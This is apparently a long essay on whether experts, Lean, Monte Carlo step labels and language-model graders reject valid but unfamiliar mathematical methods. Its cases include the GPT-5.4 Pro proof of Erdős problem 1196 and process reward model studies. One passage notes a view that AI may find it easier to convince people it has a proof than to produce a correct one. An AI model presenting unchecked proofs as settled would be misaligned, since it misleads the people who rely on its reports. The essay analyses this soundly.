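Dividing by log 12 turns these three values into probabilities. Starting from 12, we divide by 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 28%, 44% and 28%, which takes us to 6, 4 or 3. We repeat the process from the new number until we reach 1. Always dividing by the largest prime, as the older arguments in effect did, gives only the path 12, 4, 2, 1.

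Every number on such a path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can meet a primitive set at most once. A path from 12 meets the set {4, 6} at 4 in 44% of cases and at 6 in 28%, but never at both. Otherwise, it jumps to 3 and misses the set.

Alexeev and colleagues also describe the proof as a flow from larger numbers to smaller ones, which is easier to follow. Let the amount that flows from nq down to n be

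$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{nq\,\log^2(nq)}.$$

1. The total flow out of n is log n divided by n log² n, which is 1/(n log n). This is exactly what n would add to the score.
2. The flow into n is almost the same. Λ(q) averages about 1, so an integral gives a good estimate of the inflow:
$$\frac1n\int_1^\infty \frac{dt}{t\log^2(nt)} = \frac{1}{n\log n}.$$
A more careful estimate shows that the inflow never exceeds the outflow, so we can top up each number slightly to make them equal.
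3. Flow that has passed through one member of the set can never pass through another, and all of it eventually reaches numbers below x. The score is therefore at most the total flow that crosses from x or above to below x.
4. Each n below x receives about 1/(n log x) of that flow, by the same integral started at x/n. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total is about 1.

The errors in these estimates add up to at most a constant times 1/log x, which goes to zero as the conjecture requires.

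### How unusual was the method?

Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper with seven others, said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He first described the wrong turn as transferring the problem to a continuous setting, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. Another mathematician on Bloom's page objected that Erdős and Lichtman had both argued with whole numbers. Tao then explained that the older methods mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one tracked all its prime factors.

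The proof's ingredients were all known. Combinatorialists had used random chains to bound similar families of sets since the 1960s, but nobody had combined them with the von Mangoldt function on this problem. Although the method was unfamiliar to people working on primitive sets, it doesn't seem to have been very hard to find. The firm Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a claimed proof, and almost all of the ten used some kind of random chain, though none highlighted the von Mangoldt process.

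### Who checked it

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the model the problem on 13 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up. Price, who cannot verify such proofs himself, sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was important and alerted experts. Tao praised the idea on the forum while the formal verification was still under way.

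Lichtman had tried to prove this conjecture himself and got stuck. He told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand what the model meant. But he praised the argument itself. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes him calling it a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. Tao complained on Bloom's page that AI-generated proofs, including this one, dwell on routine parts and don't stress the original ones. A hurried reader could easily have given up, as Heegner's first reviewer did. Lichtman knew where earlier attempts had failed, so he was unusually well placed to see what was new.

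Nobody found out where the model got the idea. The von Mangoldt function doesn't appear in the published summary of its reasoning. This frustrated Tao, but people could still check the proof.

Lichtman and Tao shortened the argument, and in early May they and six co-authors posted a paper that develops it into a general method. The method gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and settles several other open conjectures. Recovering a known theorem is some evidence that the method is sound. In a post on his blog What's new (2026), Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He writes that AI tools had made generation and verification extremely fast here, while digesting the proof still needed slow expert work.

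### What Lean checks

Math Inc., which builds AI for mathematics, used its system Gauss to translate a version of the paper's proof into Lean. Each step in a Lean proof applies one of a fixed set of logical rules to definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. A small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules.

The kernel's result does not depend on how familiar a method is, because its rules do not take into account how often mathematicians use the method. It applies the same rules to a path that divides by random prime powers as to one that divides by the largest prime. It also does not correct errors. Tao's blog post reverses one inequality, stating that the inflow in step 2 is at least the outflow instead of at most. A reader who follows the argument can easily correct this, but the kernel would reject a proof that relied on the reversed version.

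Familiarity does matter before the kernel runs, because a person or a model must first translate the argument into Lean, which is easier when Lean's library already contains the basic theorems. A failed translation doesn't show that a proof is wrong, since the translator may have misunderstood it or been unable to fill in a step the author left out.

The translator must also state the theorem correctly. The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196* uses a single error term, shrinking to zero as x grows, that works for every primitive set. A version that allowed each primitive set its own error term would be trivial to prove, because that term could be large for x up to the set's smallest member and zero afterwards. The kernel would accept a proof of this version, and a careless reader might think the proof had settled a sixty-year-old problem.

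A subtler problem is that Lean's library assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so a divergent score would wrongly satisfy the bound. The problem doesn't arise here, because Erdős proved in 1935 that the scores are finite.

A reader also needs to know what a formal proof assumes. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* (Chen, Hariharan and colleagues) assumes one major result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, without proving it in Lean. The paper states this openly, but someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof could miss it.

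For problem 1196, Lean confirmed the theorem and the authors' version of the argument. It did not check the model's original text line by line, so the result doesn't show which of the original steps were correct. Physics World also reports criticism from the mathematician David Bessis, who points out that people can't always understand a proof that Lean can verify.

### A counterexample few people looked for

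In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a more famous Erdős conjecture. The *unit distance problem* asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots, which form 8 such pairs when arranged in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. In 1946 Erdős used a finer grid to get $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where c is a positive constant, and conjectured that the exponent for the maximum number of pairs approaches 1 as n grows.

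The model found arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs at unit distance, where ε is positive and doesn't depend on $n$. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε disproves the conjecture.

Several of these nine mathematicians think that belief in the conjecture had held people back. Bloom writes that most of the effort probably went into trying to prove it. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's, but that they had no reason to look. She made this judgement when she already knew that a counterexample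 existed.

There was another obstacle besides belief. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and it is natural to replace them with the integers of a larger number system. Will Sawin explains that any fixed system of the suitable kind gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead used a sequence of ever larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of this idea, but he found it "very scary" and made no progress.

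No checker rejected a correct step here. The experts' belief had earlier made some attempts seem not worth the time, much as a low prior delayed unfamiliar moves in AlphaGo's search. But the belief did little to stop mathematicians from accepting a written proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the argument, was soon convinced. Gowers would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation.

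### The proofs nobody reads

These two cases are good evidence against a general rule that checkers reject unfamiliar methods. In the unit distance problem, they accepted a conclusion that contradicted the common belief, although several of them had hardly known the problem before and had no such belief to give up. Checkers also had reason to be suspicious in both cases, because earlier AI claims had often not held up. On Christmas morning 2025, for example, Barreto announced an AI solution to another Erdős problem, but learned within hours that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

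But the conditions were favourable, because both arguments were short once experts had tidied them up, and both used tools some readers already knew. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of the unit distance proof if it had been a bit longer. Readers of Heegner's proof first had to learn a nearly forgotten theory, so we can't infer from these cases how quickly checkers would accept a proof like that today.

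We also can't use them to estimate how often checkers wrongly dismiss AI proofs, because we mostly hear about the proofs that checkers accept. Tao warned of a similar "survivor bias" in judging the models, since people run them thousands of times on Erdős's problems and report mainly the successes. When a reader dismisses a correct proof, the mistake usually goes unnoticed unless somebody returns to the proof. Many proofs are never judged at all. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will.

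Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, so it may be better to ignore most of these papers. Estimating how many correct proofs go unrecognised would require properly checking a random sample of the dismissed and unread papers. Lean could confirm some of the proofs, but those that nobody managed to translate into Lean would remain undecided.

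## Step labels made by letting a model finish the solution

Developers who want labels for millions of reasoning steps don't have enough people to read them all. Many instead have a language model continue the solution from a given step several times, and count how often it reaches the known answer. The result is called a *Monte Carlo label*, after methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling. Nobody judges the step itself, so it can't be rejected just for looking strange. But a valid step will probably get a bad label if the model can't use it to reach the answer.

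### From a count to a label

The procedure resembles TD-Gammon's rollouts in backgammon:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a written solution split into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
3. Have a model, the *completer*, finish the solution K times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
4. Count the attempts that end in the known answer. Call this number c.

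The label then takes one of two forms:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{K}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a completer makes eight attempts from the line "call the numbers 5 + u and 5 − u", and three of them end with 3 and 7. The soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, meaning correct.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without human annotators. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Developers still use the method. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains a model to reason about videos, uses the average of the soft labels along a solution directly as a reward.

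The method needs a final answer to check against, so it suits calculations better than proofs such as Heegner's, where everyone knew the conclusion in advance.

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguish a step's correctness from its potential, the chance of finishing the solution from that step, because only the potential depends on which model continues from there. They also warn against multiplying Monte Carlo scores together, as Lightman and colleagues did with their own scores. If a model has a 50% chance of success after each of five steps, the product is about 3%, but the chance of success from the last step is still 50%. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, they found that the last step's score alone was a better guide to the whole solution than the product.

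### A valid step that the completer can't use

Let p be the chance that one attempt from a valid step reaches the right answer. The hard label is wrong only if all K attempts fail, which happens with probability

$$(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Wrongly rejected with K = 8 | Wrongly rejected with K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
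| 0.2% | 98% | 88% |

A completer that knows the technique might be in the first row, and one that has hardly ever seen it might be in the third or fourth. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, it takes 149 attempts to bring the risk of wrongly rejecting a correct step below 5%. At 0.2%, it takes about 1,500. A solution with ten steps needs ten times as many attempts.

However, the completer doesn't have to use the step. If it ignores the u in 5 + u, goes back to factoring and still finds 3 and 7, the unfamiliar step gets a good label. Monte Carlo labeling can therefore accept 5 + u even when a teacher rejects it. The risk of a bad label is greatest on problems that the completer can't solve by any method it knows.

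On such problems, even ordinary steps may get bad labels. If the only workable route depends on an idea the completer almost never produces, it will also fail from the steps before that idea, because it would have to produce the idea itself. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels from four completers with human judgments of where each solution first went wrong. Labels that put the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong. If that label mistakenly falls on an earlier step, the unfamiliar step and the later steps that show it working might never reach the training data.

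More attempts reduce wrongful rejections but increase wrongful acceptances. If a completer recovers from a false step 5% of the time, the step is wrongly accepted in 34% of cases with eight attempts and in 96% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels were most accurate with four attempts, and attributes the decline beyond that to false steps that passed. A stronger completer can also cause wrongful acceptances. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133, where a partial solution claims that 133 is 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from that claim and fails. A stronger one notices that the claim doesn't lead to whole numbers, tries other factors and reaches the correct answer, 205, so the false step gets a label of 1.

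Soft labels don't solve the problem, since a valid step with p = 2% gets an average soft label of 0.02, hardly different from a false step's. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that correct steps in complex problems can get low soft labels for this reason, and that hard labels worked slightly better. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one success in eight before calling a step correct, and their models got worse as the requirement rose. The one-success rule, which gives the 85% in the table, is therefore the most lenient available and the best they found.

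A count of zero in eight is also weak evidence. Even a step with p = 31% produces it about one time in twenty. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the numbers of successes and attempts instead of treating the observed share as the true chance. This would let a model treat zero out of eight as less certain than zero out of 64.

A label based on a single success is also uncertain. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model as the table and concludes that steps labelled correct after few successes are the least reliable. That makes sense in general, but discarding those steps would remove many valid ones that use an unfamiliar method. When a valid step with p = 2% passes, it has exactly one success in eight 93% of the time, so a developer who discards the doubtful passes will discard nearly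 all such steps.

### How often the labels agree with people

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5-family completers with human labels on steps from the test portion of PRM800K. The labels agreed with the human verdicts on between 61.0% and 66.5% of steps. This is low, since marking every step correct would match about 73% of the human labels in PRM800K as a whole, though the test portion may have a different mix.

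Larger completers did no better. Labels made with a general model of 32 billion parameters matched human labels 63.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. A stronger completer can reach the right answer from more valid steps, but also from more false ones, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

Other studies found much better agreement. *Math-Shepherd* reports 86% on 160 steps from grade-school problems. *SPARE* (2025) reports 87% on grade-school problems but 76% on competition problems, based on a few dozen solutions each. The *Athena* team used 50 problems from PRM800K and got 78% with a weak completer and 83% with a strong one. Their result is hard to reconcile with Xie's, since both used hard labels and steps from the same source. The choice of steps may explain part of the difference, but neither paper settles the question. All of these percentages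 count wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances together.

### Correcting labels with the model's own confidence

Xie and colleagues propose two corrections, the first of which deals with wrongful acceptances. A second language model checks whether each successful attempt reached the answer by explicitly revising or contradicting the step under test. If so, the success no longer counts. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%. But it can only remove successes, so it can't correct the rejection of a valid step that had none. It might even count against a valid but unfamiliar step, if a completer changes the step to a more usual method and the second model takes that as evidence of an error.

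The second correction is meant to rescue valid steps. Xie and colleagues train a process reward model on the labels and then have it score the same steps. Where its score r differs from the label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y|>\delta\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then retrain the model and repeat, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. Their main example is a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. A model trained on the raw labels scored this step 40 out of 100, and the model trained with both corrections scored it 89.

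Base conversion is a standard technique, though, and the training data probably contained many similar steps with good labels. A model can learn from those that an occasional zero is a mistake, but not if nearly all the steps that use a technique got zeros.

Suppose the data contain 100 valid steps that use a new technique, each with p = 2%. With eight attempts per step, about 15 get a label of 1 and 85 get 0. A model that recognises the technique but has learned no other reason to favour these steps will score each at about 0.15. The 85 zeros differ from this score by 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so they stay at zero. The 15 correct labels differ from it by 0.85, so the rule replaces each with 0.15. This removes the only evidence that the technique works, and the average label falls from 0.15 to about 0.02 in a single round.

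The result would be different if the model judged the new steps by features they share with familiar valid ones, such as correct algebra. It might then score them at 0.9, and the same rule would raise the 85 zeros to 0.9. The correction therefore amplifies whatever the model has already learned about this kind of step. I expect it to help with familiar steps that the completer happened to get wrong, and to reinforce the rejection of techniques that the completer can hardly ever use. Xie and colleagues justify the rule by saying that few wrong labels remain after the first correction, so a strong disagreement is more likely to be a labelling error than a mistake by the model. This seems optimistic, given that agreement is about 70%.

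Other evidence on trusting a model's confidence is mixed. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, compared a reward model trained on human labels with one that also learned from confident predictions used as extra labels. The second model was worse at picking the best of many finished solutions (66.1% against 69.1%) but better at guiding a step-by-step search on MATH problems (64–68% against 60–62%). The researchers did not sort the steps by how familiar the method was.

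Ding and colleagues instead measure confidence by how often the completer solves the whole question from scratch. For steps close to the first apparent error, they divide the soft label by this rate. If the completer solves a question 25% of the time and succeeds in one attempt out of eight from a given step, the label rises from 0.125 to 0.5. This sensibly adjusts for hard questions, but not for unfamiliar methods. If the completer solves the question 80% of the time by its usual method but only once in eight attempts from the unfamiliar step, the label rises to only 0.16. Division also leaves a label of zero unchanged.

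### Keeping only the labels that two checkers share

Developers can also discard doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read each solution and judge its steps directly. They kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels marked the same step as the first error, or if neither marked any errors. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

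Suppose a step is valid but the completer can't finish the solution from it. If the judge accepts the step, the two disagree and this filter removes the solution from the data, so the new method gets no label. If the judge also rejects the step, it stays in the data wrongly labeled as incorrect.

*Athena* instead compared a weak completer with a strong one and kept only the labels on which they agreed. In its test, 94% of these matched the human labels, a large improvement. But both completers can fail on the same valid step. Suppose the weak one succeeds from an unfamiliar valid step 0.2% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time, with eight attempts each. Both would label the step wrong in 84% of cases and correct in 0.2%, and they would disagree in the rest. So 99.7% of the kept labels would wrongly reject the step, compared with 85% for the strong completer alone. The filter works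 well when the completers make different mistakes, but it works badly when both lack the same technique.

### How many correct solutions the trained models accept

Reward models are often tested by having them pick the best of several solutions. On that test, one of Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo models slightly outperformed a model trained on human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%, but choosing the most common answer beat both. The test scores only final answers, so a model gets credit for picking a solution with flawed steps if its final answer is correct.

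*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test, built from 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, if any. A model accepts a solution only if it finds no error in any step. The table gives results for grade-school problems and for an Olympiad-level set called OlympiadBench. The uncorrected and corrected models are from Xie and colleagues.

| Labels used in training | Correct school solutions accepted | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | First error found in flawed olympiad solutions |
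|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B) | 99.0% | 43.1% | 8.2% |
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected | 92.7% | 60.1% | 12.6% |
| Monte Carlo, with both corrections | 95.1% | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 96.4% | 85.5% | 55.7% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

On OlympiadBench, Xie's corrections nearly tripled the share of errors found but hardly changed the share of correct solutions accepted. On Omni-MATH, another Olympiad-level set, the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. The two models that Ding and colleagues trained accepted only 45% and 48% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, and three of Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered Monte Carlo models accepted between 28% and 41%.

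Monte Carlo labels don't always produce such strict models. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, it accepted 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions but found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. It accepted nearly everything, so its high acceptance rate is weak evidence that it could recognise valid steps.

Length explains little of the fall from 99.0% to 43.1%. The correct solutions average 5.1 steps on the school problems and 8.7 on the olympiad ones, and each extra step is another chance of a wrongful rejection. But if every step carried the same independent risk, a model that accepts 99.0% of the shorter solutions would accept about 98% of the longer ones. For acceptance to fall to 43.1%, the rate of wrongful rejection per step must rise from about 0.2% to about 9%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same calculation gives a rise from 0.7% to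 1.8%.

### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

These figures measure difficulty, not unfamiliarity. Twelve ordinary Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, presumably with methods common in their training data, and nobody recorded which methods were rare. The selection may also have removed unusual arguments, because Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of up to five experts agreed. The experts had doctoral-level training but hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

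To separate the two causes, researchers could have the same completer label two valid solutions to each problem, similar in length and difficulty, one using a common method and the other a rare one. None of these studies did this.

The closest experiment is in *Math-Shepherd*. The researchers trained the same base model as a completer on a set of grade-school problems, once with the questions later used to test its labels and once without them. The completer that had not seen the questions produced markedly worse labels for the same steps. Since the steps were equally difficult in both cases, the difference came from familiarity with the questions. The experiment did not test familiarity with a method, and its measure combined both kinds of labelling error. The result makes it more plausible that a completer would mislabel steps from a technique it had never seen, but it does not show how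 often the completer would reject them.

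## Language models as graders of unfamiliar solutions

Developers can also have a language model judge whether a solution is correct, which puts the model in much the same position as the teacher who balks at 5 + u. The model may reject a valid solution because it solved the problem itself and got a different answer, because the solution differs from the reference solution it was given, or because the text is unlike its training data. Researchers have good evidence that graders reject correct answers after solving a problem incorrectly themselves. They have much less evidence that graders reject methods for being unfamiliar, and several studies find that graders are more prone to accept flawed work.

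### Solving the problem and comparing answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade their own and each other's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The graders saw no reference answers, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The researchers sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved each problem. Graders accepted a larger share of correct solutions in the easier groups, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend across the groups.

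Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that graders tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

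A small model correctly answered 1/3 to this problem. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, also counted two favourable outcomes out of six. It then treated the problem as requiring Bob to return the same ball Alice had moved, calculated the probability as 1/5 and marked 1/3 as wrong. Even on that reading, the answer would be 1/6. The solver had used elementary counting, so an unfamiliar method doesn't explain the rejection. But the problem was hard for these models, which solved it in only 7.5% of attempts.

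To find out how common this is, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search GPT-4o's gradings for mistakes GPT-4o made when solving the problems itself. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4o made them when it accepted a correct solution. If the rate was similar, the mistakes would explain little about the rejections. The search was also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1-mini had to count any reasoning that contradicted the correct answer as mistaken, and a grader that rejects a correct answer will often contradict it. GPT-4.1-mini found no mistake in the other 60% or so of the rejections, and nobody sorted those by cause.

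A grader that only compared final answers with its own would accept a correct solution, whatever its method, exactly when the grader's own answer was right. Its acceptance rate on correct work would therefore equal its own success rate. Such grading can protect unfamiliar methods on problems the grader can solve. But a new method is most valuable on problems that familiar methods don't solve, where the grader's own answer is most likely to be wrong.

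A grader that compares a solution's answer with its own can do worse than a coin toss. If a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts about half of the incorrect ones, because they chose the same wrong option. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why their graders did worse than chance on the hardest verbal reasoning questions.

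Real graders don't rely on comparison alone. On problems that every model solved at least once, graders in most solver-grader pairs accepted more than 70% of the solver's correct solutions. But better solving ability helped graders surprisingly little on hard problems. On mathematics problems that the models solved 20–30% of the time, one grader could solve about 60% and another about 40%, yet both scored about 0.7 on the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. Graders also still had more trouble recognising correct solutions to hard problems when they were told to solve the problem first, were told to check step by step, or were models that reason at length before answering.

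### Right answers with wrong steps

If researchers count every solution with the right final answer as correct, some fair rejections will look wrongful. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a manual check of 90 solutions to competition problems. All 90 had the right final answer, but a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model acting as grader had marked at least one step in each as wrong. The researchers read the first marked step in each solution.

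| What the rejected step contained | Share of the 90 solutions |
|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 35.6% |
| An error that the solution corrected later | 8.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 18.9% |
| Text garbled in the division into steps | 13.3% |

The grader judged 40 of the 90 steps correctly (44.4%). One solution, for example, wrongly discarded the origin as an intersection of two circles that both pass through it, but still reached the right answer.

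The grader rejected correct reasoning in only 21 cases, and the published example is a very familiar step, substituting x = 4 into an algebraic expression. The grader was instructed not to solve the problem and to judge only whether the step was logically correct, so comparing answers is a less likely cause of these rejections, although a model may not follow such an instruction.

These shares may not hold in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who used other models and had them judge whole solutions. But they do suggest that some of the rejections in those experiments were fair, and that the true rate of wrongful rejection is lower than reported.

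In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, graders that judged each step separately rejected more solutions with right answers than graders that judged the solution as a whole. On hard problems, where few attempts succeed, they were also worse at picking a correct solution from several candidates. Such graders can easily miss an unfamiliar method that works once among many failures. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best results overall, but the gain was small. When a grader with 32 billion parameters chose among eight candidates, 52.0% of its choices were correct with averaged scores, compared with 51.1% with whole-solution scores and 50.3% with step scores.

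### Comparing with a reference solution

Many graders receive a known correct solution to compare with. In *When LLMs Help*, a study of an undergraduate computer science course, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave a grading system the marking rubric and the instructor's solution to a five-part proof question. The system, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model, graded 30 students' submissions. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant also graded each submission.

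When grading the quality of the solutions, the two assistants chose the same rubric item 87% of the time. The system's choices matched the graduate assistants' 67% of the time and the undergraduates' 63% of the time. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the system's choices matched theirs only 33% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues observed that the system sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower mark if the approach differed significantly. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to the teacher who rejects 5 + u. But they don't say how often it happened, and they describe other causes of disagreement. The system often treated a real mistake as more serious than the assistants did, and it required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. The low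 agreement on the last part may therefore have little to do with unfamiliar approaches. The study also didn't have the system grade without the instructor's solution, so that solution may not have caused the lower marks.

A larger study found no sign of the problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The study's best grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines five separate readings. Its marks were more than one point too low for 12.2% of the proofs and more than one point too high for 10.8%.

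Ma and colleagues then read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had graded inaccurately. When it gave too little credit, it had usually deducted marks for an attempt that the solver later abandoned, for the same flaw twice, or for not justifying something trivial. In one proof, the solver wrote down incorrect equations about divisors, started again and reached a valid argument. Human graders would mark only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt. None of the patterns that Ma and colleagues list involves an unfamiliar method.

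However, these proofs probably contained few unfamiliar methods. The solvers' instructions barred any result from research papers that students wouldn't meet at school or early in a mathematics degree, and said that using one would result in a mark of zero. ProofGrader's instructions also told it to credit other valid approaches. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a grader without that instruction treats unfamiliar methods.

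A comparison of o3's marks with and without the reference solution and marking scheme is better evidence that reference material doesn't generally lower the marks of good proofs. For proofs that experts had scored from 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more on average when it had this material. If o3 regularly penalised departures from the reference, good proofs should have lost marks. The average could still have risen if the few proofs that took another route lost marks.

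Marking schemes can favour the official route too. A language model wrote ProofGrader's schemes from the reference solutions. Experts who reviewed early versions noticed that partial credit usually followed the official path, and that an alternative approach leading to a weaker but meaningful result went unrecognised. An unfinished proof by a new method could therefore lose marks even if a complete one would get full marks.

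Human graders often work under a more generous rule. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. They were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may still have missed some valid non-standard proofs. Such misses are hard to detect in a study like this because, if an expert and a model both reject a valid proof for being strange, the result counts as agreement.

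### Do graders prefer predictable text?

A grader might also reject a step simply because it finds the wording or the mathematics surprising. Researchers measure this kind of surprise as *perplexity*. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. If the probabilities of n tokens are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

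$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/2, the text has a perplexity of 2, and if each probability is 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A model trained mostly on factoring would probably assign a lower probability to 5 + u than to x.

In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models favour text with low perplexity. They found that models rated such text more highly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. They studied chat responses, where taste matters a lot, so the effect may be weaker for proofs.

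If the hypothesis is right, graders should favour their own work, since a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models for this bias, using requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. For each model, they measured how often it marked a failed requirement as met in its own work, and divided this by the rate for work by unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the model favours its own work.

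On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 models favoured their own outputs (a ratio above 1), but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, most models clearly favoured their own outputs, and GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. On medical advice, where the standard was a vote among several models, two Llama models graded their own outputs more harshly than others', with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71.

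GPT-5's ratio is less dramatic than it looks because the model judged 97% of the code requirements correctly, which made the rate in the denominator very small. Another explanation is that a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program will probably overlook it again while grading, even if predictable text has no effect on its judgement. This would also fit a finding by Lu and colleagues (2025), whom Zhou and colleagues cite, that grading works particularly well when the solver and the grader come from different model families.

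Results for mathematical proofs are no clearer. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points out of 7, much more than it over-scored other models' proofs. But o3 under-scored its own proofs by 0.37 points and over-scored Gemini's by 0.31, and DeepSeek-R1 over-scored Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own. Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each proof and the general strictness of each grader. They found that scores changed by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grader was from the same family as the model that wrote the proof.

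Two graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, slightly favoured proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but this accounts for less than 3% of the variation. A new method written up in the usual style would get the same benefit as a standard one.

Favouritism is also weak evidence of wrongful rejection. Pombal and colleagues' ratio counts only cases where a model marked a failed requirement as met. A grader could overlook mistakes in its own work and still judge all valid work fairly, however unfamiliar.

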